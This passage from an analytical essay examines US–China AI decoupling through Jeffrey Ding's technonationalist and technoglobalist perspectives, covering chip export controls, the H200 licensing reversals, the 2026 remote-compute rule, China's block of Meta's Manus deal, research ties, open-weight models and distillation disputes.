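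Ding also co-wrote a 2025 paper with Siddiqui, Ibrahim and five others. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* analyses more than 40 policy and corporate documents to find subjects that the two countries could usefully discuss while remaining rivals. The evidence for what each country might agree to therefore comes partly from its companies.

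## What decoupling since 2022 shows

On 4 October 2022, three days before the US government introduced its broad controls on advanced chips, Ding told Falci that decoupling is very hard to measure. The three measures he mentioned gave different results. Both governments had published plans to rely less on each other, which suggested that the two countries were separating. But American and Chinese researchers were writing papers together as much as ever, and no two countries worked together more on AI. Patents also suggested separation, because inventors in each country seemed to be citing the other's patents less, a decline that might date back to when China joined the World Trade Organization two decades earlier.

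These measures track different actors. Plans show what governments want, and a government can want self-reliance for years before researchers write fewer joint papers. Ding also thought that people judged decoupling by the most visible industries, such as chips, which get attention because the advanced ones are a chokepoint. He thought less decoupling might be happening in smartphones, where supply is less concentrated.

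Ding described two possible futures. In the first, strategic industries divide into two supply chains, one mostly inside China and the other running through the United States and allies such as South Korea and Japan. In the second, decoupling comes in bursts, whenever an industry attracts enough political attention, and most other industries carry on much as before. He counted many software industries among those that would carry on, because they depend on open-source code. Events in AI since then can only partly test the two perspectives, because Ding already expected decoupling in chips.

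### Chips and computing power

If technonationalists are right about chokepoints, the controls should have left Chinese AI companies short of computing power and slowed them down. Technoglobalists would expect the companies to get computing power some other way, because firms in other countries could make money by supplying it. There is good evidence for both predictions.

The chokepoint has held best in lithography. By October 2023 SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei, although its most advanced process until then had been 14 nanometres (a smaller number means finer circuits). In an interview with Behuniak (2023), *Jeffrey Ding on Assessing the Implications of Huawei's 7-nm Chip*, Ding called this an impressive breakthrough but pointed out that SMIC had done it without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the controls keep out of China. SMIC used older machines that cannot draw such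 fine lines in one pass, so it had to expose each chip, shift it slightly and expose it again. Each extra pass can introduce errors, so more chips fail and the good ones cost more. Ding concluded that the lithography controls were working, but he was less sure how much they mattered, since older chips are good enough for many uses in the economy.

They are less suitable for training large AI models. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business made a similar complaint in May 2025. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes both. It is hard to see why these two would exaggerate a weakness to their own customers, though company executives may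 like to blame a foreign government for their difficulties.

American policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, and from January 2026 officials reviewed applications case by case. By July more Chinese buyers had licences, but Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own case-by-case licences. Each company's American licence allowed it to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

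For a while, both governments rationed the same chip. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The American reversals have at least two explanations. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, says that Chinese export controls on rare earths had frightened Washington into a détente. This is a technonationalist explanation, in which each state uses its chokepoint against the other. Reuters also mentions months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, which gives a company a role in making American policy. The two explanations are compatible. Officials may also have disagreed among themselves. The Information's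 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November 2026 the same bureau issued much tougher restrictions, and its press release, BIS (2026), describes them as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An analysis that treats the United States as a single actor would miss both the company's role and any disagreement among officials.

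The November rule dealt with the main way around the controls. A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent time on one in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. The rule requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. These terms come from a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which says that controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022 but that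 the long-term trend is clear.

The reported effects are large. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, in which it loses all overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year but may now have to wait until 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes both reports to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Z.AI has partly made up for limited computing power with a new model design. In late November it released a model with 750 billion parameters and said the design let it match models three or four times the size.

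Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If most of them stop serving these companies, and Chinese releases then slow down while American ones do not, technonationalists will have strong evidence that a government can cut off computing power even in a third country. If Moonshot keeps to its six months, either Chinese developers are still getting restricted computing power or they need fewer chips than everyone thought. Telling which is true would require knowing how much computing power Moonshot used and where it came from.

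Even if the controls clearly succeeded, much of that success would be due to companies. The Business Times reported that data-centre operators elsewhere in Asia were already approaching American clients to replace their Chinese ones. They did so because the American government had changed which clients were more profitable.

### Manus and the nationality of companies

The November rule works only if officials can say which companies are Chinese. Technonationalists think a government can decide this when it has to, while technoglobalists think hybrid firms will often make the answer arbitrary. China's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus is the best recent test of this disagreement, and at first sight it clearly supports the technonationalists.

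Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* gives the company's history. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version of the agent, and a related company in Singapore appeared around 2023. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. Manus then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and by December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that the press valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

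American rules were a major reason for the move. They restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's stake in Manus. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026), a company founded in China now has to refuse state funds, register abroad, keep its headquarters and data there, and earn and spend most of its money outside China to satisfy American regulators. Manus went further, closing its Chinese offices and blocking users in China. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain.

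On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the one-line notice gave no reasons and did not name Meta. By then Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the investors, including Tencent, had been paid. In August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some of their data. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, reads the decision as "substance over form", because the technology, the founders and much of the data came from China and moving the headquarters changed little. Zhou adds that the assumption that "technology is borderless" no longer holds.

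The Chinese government got its way with a company based in Singapore and a buyer based in California, but it never said that Manus was Chinese. Chambers points out that the order refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. This wording may have let officials treat the Beijing engineers, the move to Singapore and the sale as parts of the same project, without having to decide the company's nationality.

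A government can also block a deal more easily when the company's founders are within its reach. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, cites a Financial Times report that China had barred the two co-founders from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal described this as advice rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the reports are roughly right, the founders' location may have mattered more than the company's place of registration.

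The American and Chinese governments seem to have agreed more about Manus than they did about Alibaba in 2015, when Jack Ma complained that each described his company differently. American investment rules covered Manus as a Chinese company before its move. Manus and Meta thought the move had settled whether the company was Chinese, but Chinese regulators still treated its technology as Chinese afterward. TikTok also separated its American business from its Chinese one, but the United States still forced its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to reduce its stake in the American business to below 20 percent.

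But agreement about one company is not a reliable test. American officials reviewing investments consider ownership, revenue, data, algorithms and links to the state. The November rule on rented computing power depends only on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. An independent Manus with both headquarters in Singapore might therefore be allowed to rent Nvidia chips but still be considered too Chinese for Meta to buy.

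Better evidence will come from what founders do next. Gordon thinks some will set up abroad from the beginning, since those who stay lose American money and chips, and those who leave later risk a review like Manus's. Beijing was also reportedly considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment. China's securities regulator has begun steering companies away from the offshore holding structures that Chinese internet firms used for two decades, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. If the two governments' policies make hybrid firms rare, AI companies will be easier to sort by country, and technonationalist analysis will be more accurate than it was when Ding wrote the chapter.

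### Papers, people and models

Technoglobalists have the stronger starting position on research, because chip controls do not stop anyone from reading a paper. They would expect joint research to continue despite the political trouble. Technonationalists would expect governments, and institutions worried about the law, to restrict it gradually.

In 2022 Ding claimed that the United States and China were each other's main partners in AI research. This apparently still held in 2025, when a paper on cooperation in AI safety said much the same. But that could remain true even if they wrote far fewer papers together, provided they started well ahead of every other pair. The evidence on migration may also be out of date, because NSCAI's figure for Chinese graduates who stay in America is from before the controls. Settling the matter would take a yearly count, from about 2018, of joint AI papers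 as a share of each country's total, and a record of where the same group of researchers worked each year. A falling share would count against technoglobalism even if the two countries remained each other's main partners.

Some official support has survived. The Biden administration renewed the two countries' Science and Technology Agreement, which The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition* calls one of their few enduring partnerships. But legal advice alone can disrupt research ties. In March 2026, NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, announced that it would not accept submissions from Chinese companies under American sanctions because its lawyers had advised that accepting them could be illegal. Chinese organisations called for a boycott, and NeurIPS quickly withdrew the ban and blamed a misunderstanding with its legal team, as Gordon recounts.

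Knowledge also crosses the border through published models, without any co-authorship. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have all released open-weight models, which American companies can download and adapt as easily as Chinese ones can. No government can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the export of certain model weights, but its successor declined to enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed that control. However, a downloaded model does not come with the training data or the experience of the people who made it, and a large one still needs a lot of chips to run.

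Distillation lets a developer learn from a model that its owner keeps private. Using one or more accounts, the developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3, and of switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Huang disagreed with the accusations (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

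If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 is a Chinese model distilled from an American one, probably on American chips in Thailand. That would make it a very strong example for the technoglobalists. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that the model came close to the leading American systems with much less computing power. A table of national capabilities would count that performance as entirely Chinese. Kratsios drew the opposite lesson, that a rival had taken an American asset. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly.

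Most of the effort to stop distillation has come from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards against it, and one person familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters that these were part of the reason for its delay. The companies and the American government both want to stop distillation, but for different reasons. A developer that spends billions on a model has reason to stop any competitor, American or Chinese, from copying it cheaply. A technoglobalist can therefore explain the safeguards without referring to countries. One way to test that explanation would be to compare how seriously American companies treat domestic and Chinese copying.

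Z.AI's delay also makes the chip controls harder to judge, because Chinese developers lost access to American models and to overseas computing power at about the same time. If their next models are late or disappointing, supporters of each policy will claim the credit.

### Whether cutting ties was a mistake

Much of the evidence above shows that ties between the two countries' AI industries are hard to cut. This doesn't show that cutting them is unwise, though people often draw that conclusion. When the American government learned that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, it responded with a stricter rule. CEPA's *US Chips and China*, an article from another Washington think tank, argues that full and enforceable decoupling is impossible and that attempts at it have been costly. Even if full decoupling is impossible, partial decoupling could still be worthwhile. The controls could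 also work as intended and still be a bad idea, if the losses to American companies outweighed the gain in security.

Ding mostly keeps the two questions separate. He told Falci that decoupling always imposes costs on American firms, and that policymakers had decided to accept those costs to hurt China more. He described the 2022 subsidies for American chipmaking as partly compensation for the industry. A year later he told Behuniak that states with rivals need to protect some assets. He also said it would be "perfectly rational" for the United States not to respond to China's drive for self-sufficiency, a drive that might hurt China more than anyone.

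The most serious argument that the controls have backfired is that they pushed China to replace American technology. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says that they gained time but also produced a parallel industry outside Western influence. Beijing's treatment of the H200 partly supports this, since a country desperate for chips would presumably have taken all it could get. But indigenous innovation was Chinese policy long before the controls, so some of this would have happened anyway, and nobody can observe how fast China would have built its own chips if Americans had kept selling. Bresnick fears instead that Washington gave up a long-term advantage for a calmer relationship by relaxing the controls. Choosing between these views depends on how long Chinese chipmakers will take to catch up and what the United States does in that time, neither of which can be inferred from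 the number of joint papers or rented chips.
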